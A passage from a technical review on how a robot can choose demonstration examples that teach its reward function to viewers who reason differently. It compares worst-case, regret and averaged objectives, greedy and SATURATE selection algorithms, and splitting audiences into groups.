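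Manski doesn't think this is a good reason to reject minimax regret, and cites the economist Amartya Sen's argument that such axioms can't settle the matter without the context of the decision. Here the switch seems defensible because S shows that the noisy viewer is much easier to teach than the robot had assumed, which makes leaving them at 0.40 a worse failure.

### Choosing between sets at random

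A robot can reduce the largest expected regret by drawing the set at random. If it shows P with probability $p$ and Q otherwise, the exact viewer's expected regret is $0.40(1-p)$ and the noisy viewer's is $0.30p$. These are equal at $p = 4/7$:

$$0.40 \times \tfrac{3}{7} \;=\; 0.30 \times \tfrac{4}{7} \;\approx\; 0.171$$

The skeptical viewer's expected regret is lower, about 0.136. The largest expected regret therefore drops from 0.30 to about 0.171, and adding R to the draw can't reduce it further. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014) gives the general result that the best random mixture never has a larger maximum expected regret than the best single option. This assumes that the state of the world, here the viewer's type, doesn't depend on the draw's outcome.

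Manski describes a version for medicine, in which a planner gives some patients one treatment and the rest another because nobody knows which is better. A car company could likewise show P to four of every seven passengers and Q to the other three. The benefit to a single passenger is less clear, because an exact viewer who gets Q still falls short by 0.40, which is more than any viewer would if the robot always showed P.

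Randomizing doesn't help with the other two objectives in this table. The average score of a mixture lies between the averages of its parts, so it can't beat Q. The skeptical viewer never scores above 0.55, so no mixture can beat R's guarantee.

### Objectives between the average and the worst case

A designer often knows something about the weights but not their exact values. The robot can then consider a whole range $W$ of possible weights and choose the set with the best average under the least favorable ones:

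$$\max_D \; \min_{w \in W} \; \sum_m w_m\, V(D,m)$$

This objective is the average when $W$ contains a single set of weights and the worst case when $W$ contains every possible set. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) treats it as a standard rule, called Gamma-minimax, and gives a matching version for regret.

Suppose the designer is confident only that each of the three viewers deserves a weight of at least 0.2. In the worst case, the remaining 0.4 goes to whichever viewer does worst. P then scores 0.49, Q 0.56 and R 0.55, so the robot shows Q. If the minimum weight were below one sixth, it would show R instead.

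The designer may not need numerical probabilities. Anderson and Zachary suggest ranking scenarios by likelihood, so that an extreme scenario can't get more weight than the ordinary one it came from. If skeptical passengers are no more common than either exact or noisy ones, Q's average can't fall below 0.60, while R's is always 0.55 and P's could be as low as 0.40. This judgment is enough to change the choice from R to Q.

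Another compromise is to average over only the worst-served fraction of viewers, a measure that finance researchers call conditional value at risk. The robot ranks the viewers by score and averages over, say, the bottom half. With three equally likely viewers, averaging over the bottom third gives the worst-case objective, and averaging over the whole group gives the ordinary average. Over the bottom half, R scores 0.55 and Q scores 0.533. Q overtakes R once the fraction exceeds two thirds, and it scores 0.575 over the bottom 80%.

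A simpler measure would be the score at the cutoff itself, such as the score that 90% of viewers reach. Brown and colleagues reject this kind of measure partly because it ignores how badly the remaining 10% do. They use a blend of the overall average and the average over the worst fraction:

$$\kappa \cdot \text{average over everyone} \;+\; (1-\kappa)\cdot \text{average over the worst fraction}$$

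They tested it on a simulated factory where the task was to decide when to replace machine parts without knowing the cost of waiting. The plan chosen only for its average result never replaced anything. Plans chosen with some weight on the worst 1% of outcomes replaced parts some of the time. They did slightly worse on average, but their worst outcomes were much less severe. This test was about choosing a robot's own actions, and whether the tradeoff is as favorable when choosing example sets depends on the values in the cross-test table.

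A designer can also set a pass mark and choose the set that gets the most viewers over it. With a pass mark of 0.55, R gets all three passengers over, Q gets two and P gets one. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) applies this idea to explanations of a robot's plan. The strict version requires one explanation that works for every possible model of the listener, while the looser version measures the total probability of the models for which an explanation works. According to *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), covering every possible user model may mean giving people a large amount of information.

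### Evidence from people and simulations

No published study appears to have chosen examples with a worst-case objective and tested them on people who infer a robot's reward. Recent methods, including Narayan's and those in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, still choose examples for a single kind of reasoning.

Two older user studies give indirect and mixed evidence. In the driving study by Huang and colleagues, the physical-distance sets tended to do best both across the simulated viewers and with people. This result weakly supports robust objectives, although Huang and colleagues built each set for a single observer model.

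The medical task that Lage and colleagues studied shows how the worst-case and minimax-regret objectives can choose badly by protecting a kind of viewer who is almost absent. On the simulated scores, both objectives would choose the set of examples built for inferring rewards, but people did better with the set built for copying.

The closest simulation is in *Understanding Robot Minds* (Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues, 2024). A delivery robot teaches teams of three simulated people how it trades off crossing rubble, recharging and taking extra steps. Some of these people are novices and some are proficient, and the researchers estimated their learning rates from an earlier study of people. After each round of examples and tests, the robot picks the next examples for the member who knows least, the member who knows most, or one of two combinations of everyone's beliefs.

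Across 240 simulated teams, the choice of target had no significant effect on the number of rounds (p = 0.74) or on the team's average knowledge (p = 0.16). But strategies that targeted an individual worked better when everyone was a novice, and those that targeted the combined beliefs worked better when everyone was proficient. The study is an imperfect test of the worst-case objective because it reports the team's average knowledge rather than the lowest member's, and because under every strategy the robot moved to a new concept only after all three members had learned the current one. That rule already protects the slowest learner, so it may have hidden much of the benefit of targeting them. Jayaraman and colleagues planned a study with people as the next step.

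### Matching the objective to the viewers

For one passenger whose style is unknown, the weights are the probabilities of each style. If a pilot study with similar passengers supports those probabilities, the average is the natural choice. If nothing supports them, minimax regret limits how much can be lost by not knowing the style. Knowing the style would be better than either, and would raise the expected score in the table from 0.60 to 0.75.

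A video for thousands of passengers is different because the weights are shares of a real audience. The average is therefore close to what the audience will learn, but the same minority loses out every time the video plays. Averaging over the worst-served fraction suits this case, with the fraction set to the size of the smallest group the company is unwilling to neglect. If a pilot study gives only rough shares, using the worst case over a range of weights can cover the study's margin of error.

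In a safety briefing for road workers, everyone needs to understand how the car behaves near people. Regret is a poor fit because a viewer who is hard to teach can have low regret despite a bad result. The worst case fits better, if there is evidence for every viewer on the list. A practical variant is to set a minimum score for every viewer and choose the set with the best average among those that meet it. With a minimum of 0.50, Q and R both qualify and the robot shows Q. With 0.55, only R qualifies. With 0.60, neither does, and the designer needs more examples or separate briefings rather than a different objective. Zhu and colleagues start from a similar requirement. They fix the largest error that any student may have and look for the smallest set that stays within it.

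## Computing one set that works across the family

Once a designer has listed the plausible viewers and chosen an objective, the robot has to find a good example set. It can't try every set, because there are more than $10^{36}$ ways to pick ten of the 21,216 situations in the driving simulator. It can reduce the computation by dropping viewers who can't affect the answer and by building the set one example at a time. Adding examples one at a time has a mathematical guarantee for some objectives and observer models, but it can fail completely for others.

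### Shrinking the family to its hardest members

Suppose all the viewers are elimination observers who measure distance in the same way and start with the same prior, but have different tolerances. Write $d_E(\theta)$ for the distance between the car's trajectory in situation $E$ and the best trajectory for the candidate reward $\theta$. After watching the set $S$, a viewer with tolerance $\tau$ has removed the candidates

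$$K_\tau(S) = \{\theta : d_E(\theta) > \tau \text{ for at least one } E \in S\}$$

A distance that exceeds a large tolerance also exceeds every smaller one, so every viewer removes all the rewards that the most tolerant viewer removes. No viewer removes the true reward, because its distance is always zero. A set that leaves the most tolerant viewer with only the true reward therefore does the same for every other viewer.

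A shorter set may not rule out every wrong reward, but the most tolerant viewer still assigns the lowest probability to the true one, so the robot can plan for that viewer alone under the worst-case objective. This shortcut doesn't generally work for the average or regret objectives, because a less tolerant viewer might learn more from a different set.

Soft observers who differ only in $\lambda$ also have a hardest member. The true reward has a distance of zero, so its likelihood is always $e^0 = 1$. If $D_\theta(S)$ is the total distance for candidate $\theta$ over all the examples in $S$, the viewer's final belief in the truth is

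$$P(\theta^* \mid S) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{\theta \neq \theta^*} \frac{P(\theta)}{P(\theta^*)}\, e^{-\lambda D_\theta(S)}}$$

No term in the sum grows as $\lambda$ increases, so the noisiest viewer, the one with the smallest $\lambda$, ends with the lowest probability whatever the robot shows.

This argument requires unnormalized likelihoods. A normalized model rescales them so that the probabilities of all possible trajectories add up to one for each candidate reward, and the noisiest viewer may then not be the worst case. Suppose there are ten possible trajectories, all equally good under the true reward, so each has a probability of 10% at any noise level. Under the one wrong candidate, the trajectory that the car drives is second best, at a distance of 1 from the best, and the eight others are at a distance of 10. A viewer who initially gives the true reward a probability of 50% ends at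 48% if $\lambda$ is 0.01, 27% if it is 1 and 68% if it is 3. Huang and colleagues found that normalizing made very little difference in their driving task and left their likelihoods unnormalized.

### What it costs to plan for the noisiest viewer

Take ten wrong rewards that start out as likely as the true one, and suppose that every example has a distance of 1 for each of them. After $n$ examples, the viewer's belief in the truth is $1/(1+10e^{-\lambda n})$. To reach 95%, the robot needs $10e^{-\lambda n} \le 1/19$, or

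$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 190}{\lambda} \;\approx\; \frac{5.25}{\lambda}$$

A viewer with $\lambda = 2$ needs 3 examples and one with $\lambda = 0.5$ needs 11. If the robot doesn't know which of them is watching, it has to show 11 to guarantee 95%, eight more than the less noisy viewer needs. Adding a viewer with $\lambda = 0.1$ to the family would raise the number to 53.

Larger differences between trajectories reduce the number of examples needed. If each example had a distance of 4 instead of 1, the viewer with $\lambda = 0.5$ would need only 3. The number of wrong rewards has less effect, because doubling it adds only $\ln 2/\lambda$ to the bound, or about 1.4 examples for this viewer.

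The formula assumes that a viewer learns as much from the eleventh example as from the first. Real viewers may not, since the number of examples barely correlated with people's scores in the driving study. Eleven similar examples might therefore bore a noisy viewer without getting them to 95%.

### Why different distance measures have no single hardest viewer

The shortcut fails when viewers measure distance differently. Suppose that under one wrong reward, the car should drive half a meter closer to its neighbor, and keeping the wider gap scores much lower. A viewer who sees the wider gap and judges by lost reward rules this candidate out, while one who judges by physical distance may not notice the half meter. Under another wrong reward, the best path might be in a different lane but score almost the same as the path shown, so only the viewer who judges by physical distance rules it out.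 Neither viewer is harder to teach in every situation, so the robot has to account for both.

Elimination and soft observers can also differ in this way even when they use the same measure. Examples with a distance of 1 meter never teach an elimination observer whose tolerance is 2 meters, but they gradually teach a soft one. A single example at 3 meters is enough to teach the elimination observer but leaves the soft one unsure.

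For the worst-case objective, the robot can therefore keep only the hardest viewer of each kind. This shrinks a family of eleven elimination observers (five tolerances for lost reward, five for physical distance and one viewer who judges by maneuver) to three. The robot can usually drop the perfect judge too. If every reward has a single best trajectory in each situation, any visible difference means some lost reward, so the perfect judge removes everything that the other elimination observers remove.

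### Greedy selection for the average viewer

The usual way to build a set is greedy selection, in which the robot repeatedly adds whichever example raises the score most. It works well for scores with diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodular. A score $F$ is submodular if, for every set $A$ contained in a larger set $B$ and every example $e$ outside $B$,

$$F(A \cup \{e\}) - F(A) \;\ge\; F(B \cup \{e\}) - F(B)$$

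Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, illustrate submodularity with sensors that each cover a disc of ground. A new sensor adds less when other sensors already cover part of its disc. Similarly, each example shown to an elimination observer rules out a fixed set of wrong rewards, some of which earlier examples may already have ruled out. The total number of wrong rewards removed is therefore submodular.

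The average objective keeps this property. If the inequality holds for each viewer, it still holds after multiplying each viewer's score by a positive weight and adding the results. A bonus for covering every type of maneuver also has diminishing returns, so the robot can include it.

For a submodular score that never falls when the robot adds an example, greedy selection reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score for a set of the same size. To see why, suppose the best set has $k$ examples. Adding all of them to the robot's current set would close the gap to the best score, so by diminishing returns at least one of them would close at least $1/k$ of the gap. Greedy selection therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap at every step. After $k$ steps, the gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the best score, which is less than $1/e$ of it. This guarantees 75% of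 the best score for two examples and 65% for ten. No fast algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Diminishing returns also reduce computing time. Scoring all 21,216 situations in each of ten rounds takes about 212,000 calculations. But an example's gain never grows from one round to the next, so the robot can skip any example whose old gain is below the best new gain it has found in the current round. Dutta and colleagues note that this "lazy" version selects the same set and is often orders of magnitude faster.

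The 63% refers to wrong rewards removed, and the viewer's final belief in the true reward can be much lower. If the best set removes all ten wrong rewards, greedy selection is guaranteed to remove at least seven. The viewer may then be left with four candidates and put 25% on the true one. The viewer's belief in the true reward also doesn't have diminishing returns. With four wrong rewards, removing two raises that belief from 20% to 33%, and removing the other two raises it to 100%.

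For a single elimination observer with a uniform prior, ranking sets by the number of wrong rewards removed gives the same order as ranking them by belief in the true reward. For an audience, the two rankings may differ. Suppose there are four wrong rewards and two viewers. A set that removes all four for one viewer and none for the other removes two on average, and the viewers' average belief in the truth is 60%. A set that removes three for each viewer has a higher average removal but an average belief of only 50%. A designer who cares about belief should therefore use removals to search for sets and probabilities to compare the results.

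### A case where greedy selection needs an extra example

Suppose an audience contains exact viewers, who notice every difference between trajectories, and visual viewers, who notice only large physical differences. There are four wrong rewards, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the robot can choose from three examples, e1, e2 and e3. In e1, each wrong reward would have produced a slightly different trajectory, but the differences are too small for visual viewers to notice. The differences in e2 and e3 are obvious. The designer gives exact viewers a weight of 0.6.

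| Example | Exact viewer removes | Visual viewer removes | Weighted average removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | a, b, c, d | none | 2.4 |
| e2 | a, b | a, b | 2.0 |
| e3 | c, d | c, d | 2.0 |

Together, e2 and e3 teach every viewer. Greedy selection starts with e1 because it has the highest average, but it then has to add both e2 and e3 for the visual viewer, which makes e1 redundant. If the robot stops after two examples, the weighted average is 3.2 out of 4, or 80%, which is within the guarantee. But the visual viewer still can't rule out two wrong rewards, so it puts only 33% probability on the true one.

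If exact viewers have a weight below 0.5, greedy selection starts with e2 or e3 and finishes in two examples. Dropping the exact viewer from the family also fixes the problem, whatever the weights. The exact viewer removes everything the visual viewer removes, so the robot can plan for the visual viewer alone, and greedy selection then picks e2 and e3.

### Why greedy selection fails for the worst-served viewer

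When no viewer is hardest in every situation, the worst-case objective needs a different method. If there are two viewers and each of two examples is useful to a different one, showing either example alone leaves the lowest score at zero, while showing both raises it to one. The second example adds more after the first than on its own, which violates diminishing returns, so the minimum of several submodular scores need not be submodular. Greedy selection stalls here because neither example alone raises the minimum, and a robot that stops when nothing helps would show no examples.

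Weak examples can make greedy selection return a misleading result instead of an empty one. In *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, Krause, McMahan and colleagues add two examples that each teach both viewers very little, say 0.01. With room for two examples, greedy selection picks these because only they raise the minimum on their own. Both viewers end at 0.02, although the two useful examples would have brought both to 1.

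Simple fixes have weak guarantees. The robot could divide the examples equally among the viewers and choose each share greedily for one of them. This guarantees each viewer at least 39% of the best score they could get from a full-length set when there are two viewers, but only 18% when there are five. The robot could also run greedy selection on a weighted average of the viewers' scores. Udwani (2017), in *Multi-objective Maximization of Monotone Submodular Functions with Cardinality Constraint*, notes that for any fixed weights, the guarantee for the worst-served viewer shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of viewers.

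Krause and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can in general guarantee any fixed fraction of the best worst-case score, however small. For example, each viewer might learn everything from any example on a personal list and nothing from the rest. The worst-case score is then one if the set includes something from every list and zero otherwise. A fast algorithm that guaranteed even a millionth of the best score would have to find such a set whenever one exists, which would solve a standard problem that computer scientists believe has no fast solution.

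### SATURATE, step by step

Krause and colleagues get around this by letting the robot show more examples. Their algorithm, SATURATE, also appears in the journal version of the paper, *Robust Submodular Observation Selection* (Krause, McMahan and colleagues, 2008). They designed it for placing sensors and planning experiments, but it works for any family of submodular scores. It searches for the highest score that every viewer can reach:

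1. Pick a target score $c$ halfway between the highest target it has reached so far and the lowest it has failed to reach.
2. Cap each viewer's score at $c$, so that progress beyond the target doesn't count.
3. Average the capped scores and add examples greedily until the average equals $c$. This happens only when every viewer has reached the target.
4. If the set is short enough, keep it and try a higher target. If it is too long, try a lower one.

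Capped submodular scores are still submodular, and so is their average, so greedy selection works well in the third step. The cap also makes the algorithm favor examples that help viewers who are still below the target, because improving the score of a viewer who has already reached it doesn't raise the average.

In the case of e1, e2 and e3, each viewer can remove up to four wrong rewards. With a limit of two examples, the search goes as follows:

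| Target $c$ | Capped average for e1 | Capped average for e2 or e3 | Set built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | e2 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.00 | e2, e3 |
| 3.5 | 1.75 | 2.00 | e2, e3 |
| 3.75 | 1.88 | 2.00 | e2, e3 |

The table shows e2 where e2 and e3 tie. Because of the cap, e1 never comes first, and SATURATE finds the set that teaches everyone. The algorithm does not use the weight of 0.6 because it treats all viewers equally.

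The formal guarantee is that the worst-served viewer does at least as well as with the best set of $k$ examples, as long as the robot may show up to $\alpha k$ examples, where

$$\alpha = 1 + \ln\Big(\max_{e} \sum_i F_i(e)\Big)$$

Here $F_i(e)$ is the score that viewer $i$ gets from example $e$ alone. The scores must be whole numbers, which suits a count of wrong rewards removed. But with five viewers and an example that removes 50 wrong rewards for each of them, $\alpha$ is about 6.5, so matching the best ten examples could take 65. Krause and colleagues also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a noticeably smaller factor, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty.

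Running SATURATE without the extra examples gives up the guarantee but worked well in the paper's experiments. One experiment chose rainfall sensors from 167 locations to reduce the uncertainty at the worst-covered location. SATURATE did much better than greedy selection. It did about as well as a carefully tuned search method, and better when placing 30 or more sensors. Its average uncertainty was also close to that of sensors chosen to reduce the average. The experiment involved no viewers, but if teaching sets behave the same way, protecting the worst-served viewer may not make the set much worse for the others.

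### Newer methods that stay within the limit

The hardness result applies when the number of viewers grows with the number of examples. Udwani proved that when there are few viewers compared with examples, an algorithm can come close to the 63% guarantee without exceeding the limit. That algorithm was far too slow for large problems, so Udwani also gave a faster one with a guarantee of about 40%.

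*An Asymptotically Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Multiobjective Submodular Maximization at Scale* (Spaeh and Miyauchi, 2025) presents an algorithm that has the stronger guarantee and is fast enough to use in practice. At each step, the algorithm finds probabilities for the available examples such that a random draw would, on average, help every viewer enough. It draws one example, adds it to the set and repeats. A viewer who falls behind through bad luck gets more weight in later draws. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm built 20 sets and kept the best.

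The guarantee holds only for very large sets. For $m$ viewers and an allowed shortfall of $\epsilon$ below 63%, Spaeh and Miyauchi's proof requires at least

$$108\,\frac{m}{\epsilon^3}\ln m$$

examples. For three viewers and a guarantee of 53%, that is more than 350,000, and no passenger will watch that many. The algorithm can still be useful for short sets, because it did better than SATURATE in most of the experiments, which involved covering and influencing networks. SATURATE won in one case with a small limit, though, and short sets are what a robot needs.

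A robot with ten examples to show should therefore run several methods and keep the set that does best in the cross-test. For small problems, it can find the best set exactly. Situations that rule out the same rewards for every viewer are interchangeable, so the robot needs to consider only one of each kind. With two viewers and four wrong rewards, there are at most 256 kinds, and a computer can check all 32,640 pairs of them almost instantly.

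### Which guarantees soft observers lose

For soft observers, examples still have diminishing returns if the robot scores a set by the weight it takes off wrong rewards, measured before the viewer's beliefs are rescaled to add up to one. Each example adds a fixed distance to the total $D_\theta(S)$ for every wrong reward $\theta$. The weight taken off that reward is proportional to $1 - e^{-\lambda D_\theta(S)}$, which rises more and more slowly as the total grows. The weight removed is therefore submodular, and so is its weighted average over viewers with different values of $\lambda$. Greedy selection keeps its 63% guarantee for this score.

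The guarantee doesn't apply to the viewer's actual belief in the truth. In the earlier case with ten wrong rewards and $\lambda = 0.5$, the first four examples raise belief from 9% to 14%, 21%, 31% and then 42%, each adding more than the one before.

*Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* gives a weaker guarantee for noisy learners who sort images. Greedy selection on the weight removed does bring the learner's expected error down to a target $\epsilon$. The proof limits the number of examples by comparison with the best set for a much stricter target:

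$$n \;\le\; \mathrm{OPT}\Big(\frac{P_0\,\epsilon}{2}\Big)\,\ln\frac{1}{P_0\,\epsilon}$$

Here $P_0$ is the learner's starting belief in the correct rule, and $\mathrm{OPT}(x)$ is the smallest number of examples that brings the error down to $x$. With ten wrong rules, equal starting beliefs and a target error of 5%, greedy selection may need up to 5.4 times as many examples as the smallest set that reaches an error of 0.23%. This is a worst-case bound, and typical sets may be much smaller.

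SATURATE's guarantee also becomes much weaker, because soft observers' scores aren't whole numbers. Rounding them to three decimals and multiplying by 1,000 adds 6.9 to $\alpha$. The robot can instead require a minimum total distance for each wrong reward. In the case with ten equally likely wrong rewards, a viewer is sure to reach 95% once every wrong reward has a total distance of at least $\ln 190/\lambda$. The robot can cap each total at that value, add the capped totals and select examples greedily until every total reaches the cap. This may take more examples than necessary, because a viewer can still reach 95% when one wrong reward falls short, if the others exceed the minimum by enough.

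With normalized likelihoods, even the weight-removed guarantee can fail, because an example may lower the viewer's belief in the truth, as with the viewer whose belief fell from 50% to 27%. The guarantee can also fail for copiers, since a new example may lead them to copy the wrong action in similar situations. The robot can still run greedy selection for these viewers, but the designer needs the cross-test to find out whether the set is good.

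### A 2026 method for several environments

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses greedy selection in two stages. In its setting, a person teaches a reward to a machine by demonstrating the best behavior, comparing two trajectories, correcting one or stopping the machine partway. Each piece of feedback rules out some of the possible reward weights, as an example does for the perfect judge.

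The HSCOT method first lists every constraint on the weights that any feedback in the training environments could provide. It then greedily picks environments until together they can provide all of these constraints. Finally, it greedily picks feedback within those environments until the learner has received every constraint.

"Robust" in the title means that the learned reward still produces good behavior when the environment's layout or physics changes, not that the same feedback works for learners who reason differently. Larian and colleagues use a single learner, a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, and assume feedback without noise. They judge the result by its average over environments, not by the worst one. They define regret as the reward the machine loses by acting on what it learned instead of on the true reward.

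A proof by Larian and colleagues motivates the separate stage for environments. It shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave several rewards possible if that environment never forces a choice between certain features. A robot that teaches people faces the same limit if it shows its behavior only on empty highways.

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on 50 small grid worlds and 50 mazes with lava, holding out a fifth of each, and repeated the experiment ten times. Machines taught with HSCOT lost no reward in the held-out grid worlds and almost none in the held-out mazes. Machines that received the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did worse. With demonstrations alone, HSCOT used an average of 4.3 grid worlds and 5.5 mazes, while random selection used 5.2 and 7.1. The experiment compared HSCOT only with random selection, so it doesn't establish whether two stages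 work better than ordinary greedy selection over all the feedback at once.

A designer could adapt the method to a family of elimination observers by replacing the list of constraints with a list of pairs, each a viewer and a wrong reward. An example covers a pair if it makes that viewer drop that reward, and a set that covers every pair teaches every viewer in the family. Larian and colleagues did not try this, and they leave noisy feedback to future work.

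## Teaching a mixed audience with one shared set, or splitting it

A set of examples that works for every kind of viewer can be long, and much of the audience may not need most of it. A robot teaching several people can instead split them into groups and show each group a shorter set. This saves time when some viewers just need more examples than others, although one shared set can still teach everyone. But if viewers disagree about what an example means, a shared set may fail however long it is.

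### The class teaching dimension

The clearest results concern learners much simpler than a person watching a car. Zhu and colleagues define the class teaching dimension as the smallest number of examples that brings every learner in a class within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the target, when all of them see the same examples:

$$\min_D \; |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{error}_A(D) \le \epsilon \;\text{ for every learner } A$$

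This version of the worst-case objective fixes the result and minimizes the number of examples. The tolerance is necessary because the learners in some classes can't all reach the target exactly. For example, if two learners fit a line to data and shrink its slope toward zero by different amounts, no finite set of examples gives both exactly the right slope.

The student who learns an average from data shows how the cost depends on the class. Suppose this student's starting guess $\mu_0$ counts for as much as $k$ observations, so that a stubborn student has a large $k$. (Formally, $k$ is the variance of the data divided by the variance of the student's prior belief.) After $n$ examples, the student's estimate is

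$$\frac{x_1 + \dots + x_n + k\mu_0}{n + k}$$

Now take a class with the same $k$ but with starting guesses that range from $L$ to $U$. The examples add the same amount to everyone's estimate, so the two most extreme students still differ by $k(U-L)/(n+k)$. The best the teacher can do is choose examples that put the truth halfway between these two students, which leaves each of them wrong by half the gap. Zhu and colleagues measure error as a squared distance, so the teacher needs

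$$\frac{k\,(U-L)}{2(n+k)} \le \sqrt{\epsilon} \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \;\ge\; k\left(\frac{U-L}{2\sqrt{\epsilon}} - 1\right)$$

This formula doesn't include the number of students, so forty students with guesses ranging from 4 to 6 need no more examples than two students with guesses of 4 and 6.

Suppose the true average is 10, the students' initial guesses run from 4 to 6, both variances are 1 and the tolerance is 0.01, which allows a final guess to be 0.1 away from the true average. The formula gives nine examples. If these add up to 95, the student who started at 4 ends at 9.9 and the one who started at 6 ends at 10.1. If the students are more stubborn, with a prior variance of 0.1, $k$ is 10 and the class needs 90 examples.

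### Splitting a class of simple learners

A single example can teach students whose starting guesses are close together. In the first class, one example works for any group whose guesses span no more than 0.4, so five groups cover the range from 4 to 6. The group with the lowest guesses sees only the value 15.8, and the group with the highest sees only 14.2. In the stubborn class, one example covers a span of 0.22, so the teacher needs ten groups.

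The table compares these options with teaching 30 students one by one:

| Class | Method | Examples the teacher shows | Examples each student sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior variance 1 | One shared set | 9 | 9 |
| Prior variance 1 | Five groups | 5 | 1 |
| Prior variance 0.1 | One shared set | 90 | 90 |
| Prior variance 0.1 | Ten groups | 10 | 1 |
| Either | One by one | 30 | 1 |

Splitting the audience into groups reduces both the total number of examples the teacher gives and the number each student sees. Teaching students one by one doesn't reduce the number each student sees any further, and it requires more examples from the teacher whenever there are more students than groups. With only three students, one-by-one teaching would take three examples in total, the fewest of the options.

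Splitting helps more when students are more stubborn. Ten groups are enough for this range of guesses however large $k$ is, because students who start within 0.2 of each other can always share an example. The shared set, however, can grow without limit as $k$ increases.

The number of groups needed also depends on where the students' starting guesses fall within the range. If they all start at one end or the other, two groups are enough. A single outlier can greatly increase the number of examples a shared class needs. Students with guesses between 4 and 4.4 need one example, but adding a student who starts at 8 raises the number to 19. Teaching that student separately takes two examples in total. Zhu and colleagues also mention a teacher who gives up on a small fraction of the class. This can greatly reduce the number of examples, but they call it ethically questionable. Splitting the class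 can achieve much of the same reduction while still teaching everyone.

Splitting a class reduces the number of examples needed only if each group contains similar learners. Zhu and colleagues simulated 1,000 learners who fit a line and shrink its slope by different amounts. Teaching the whole class together took 45 examples, and teaching each learner separately took 1,000. The best division took 12 examples, one for each of 12 groups. With equal-sized groups of similar learners, the lowest total was 21 examples, using about 20 groups. Random groups didn't help, because each one needed about as many examples as the whole class, so a dozen of them would need roughly 500.

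These results are too optimistic for a robot for two reasons. The first is that the teacher can invent any data. To teach the lowest group of stubborn students with one example, it has to show a value of about 69 when the true average is 10. A robot that shows its real best behavior may have no example that extreme, so it would need more than one example for each group.

The second is that the teacher knows everyone's starting guess. A student who starts at 4 but ends up in the highest group of the first class sees 14.2 and estimates 9.1, an error nine times the tolerance. With the shared set, the same student would be within 0.1 of the truth without any sorting.

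### Learners who move at different speeds

*Iterative Classroom Teaching* (Yeo, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2019) studies learners who differ in both speed and starting point. Each learner adjusts a set of weights after every example. The teacher sees everyone's current weights and picks the next example to reduce the average squared error as much as possible.

An example has a direction, which determines the combination of weights it corrects, and a strength $s$. It multiplies a learner's error in that direction by

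$$1 - \eta s$$

where $\eta$ is the learner's learning rate. Suppose one learner has a rate of 0.6 and another has a rate of 0.1. An example with a strength of 1/0.6 removes the fast learner's error completely but leaves the slow learner with five sixths of theirs. The slow learner needs 13 such examples to get below a tenth of the original error. A strength of 10 would correct the slow learner in one step, but the fast learner would overshoot and end up five times as far from the target.

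The fastest learner therefore limits how strong a shared lesson can be. Yeo and colleagues suggest grouping learners whose rates are within a factor of two of each other, which allows stronger examples in each group. Learners with rates between 0.1 and 0.6 would form three groups.

Teaching everyone together can still be efficient for the teacher. Yeo and colleagues prove that the number of shared examples grows with the number of weights or the number of learners, whichever is smaller. The total for one-by-one teaching always grows with the number of learners. The difference is large for 300 learners with 25 weights each.

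To compare the options, Yeo and colleagues add up the two costs that the table for the simple learners kept separate:

$$\text{cost} = T + b\,S$$

Here $T$ is the total number of examples the teacher shows, $S$ is the average number a learner sees, and $b$ is the weight given to the learners' time. Because $S$ is an average, setting $b$ to the number of learners counts each learner's time the same as the teacher's.

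This formula also works for viewers of a robot. Take the two soft observers from the earlier calculation, who needed 3 examples ($\lambda = 2$) and 11 examples ($\lambda = 0.5$) to reach 95%, and suppose that each describes half of a 20-person audience:

| Method | $T$ | $S$ | Cost if $b = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared set | 11 | 11 | 231 |
| Two groups | 14 | 7 | 154 |
| One by one | 140 | 7 | 280 |
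| One shared set, with less noisy viewers leaving after 3 | 11 | 7 | 151 |

Splitting the audience into two groups takes less teaching than using one shared set whenever $b$ is above 0.75. Starting everyone on the same examples and letting people leave once they have learned enough takes the least. This works because any three of the examples are enough for the less noisy viewers. If viewers differ in what they notice, the short sets they need may have little in common, and letting people leave early won't save as much.

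In simulations with 300 learners, Yeo and colleagues found that the best method depended on $b$ and on how much the learning rates varied. The shared lesson was best when both were low, one-by-one teaching was best when both were high, and grouping by learning rate was best in between. Splitting a class of similar learners only added work for the teacher, but splitting a more diverse class reduced even the teacher's total work.

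A second simulation used 60 learners who had to tell moths from butterflies. The researchers based the learners' initial mistakes on image labels from 67 online workers, and identified four types of learner. When all four types were taught together, the lesson began with a tiger moth, which helped learners who mistook tiger moths for butterflies, but two of the other types would have gained more from seeing a butterfly. When learners were grouped by type, the teacher needed only a few more examples in total than for the shared lesson, and each learner saw considerably fewer.

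All the learners in these experiments were simulated. Yeo and colleagues also used handwriting from 1,014 children to work out which letters a robot should show to children with different writing problems, but they don't report whether children improved. Their simulated teacher sees every learner's weights at each step, while a robot can only estimate what people believe. When the simulated teacher had only noisy estimates, a shared lesson took longer but still needed far fewer examples in total than teaching learners one by one with perfect information.

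### When one set can't teach everyone a reward

The classes in these two papers can all learn from one set of examples if it is long enough. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Melo and Lopes, 2021) shows that this isn't always true of learners who infer a reward. In that paper, each learner has to carry out a task itself and has its own model of where each action leads. A learner succeeds if it infers a reward that makes it behave as well as possible under that model.

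In one of their examples, two learners stand at a fork. The short route leads directly to a place that pays 1 point at every step. The long route leads to a second junction, where the correct turn goes to a place that pays 2 points at every step and the wrong turn goes to a place that pays nothing. Both learners multiply a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step they have to wait for it. For learner A, every move works, so the routes are worth

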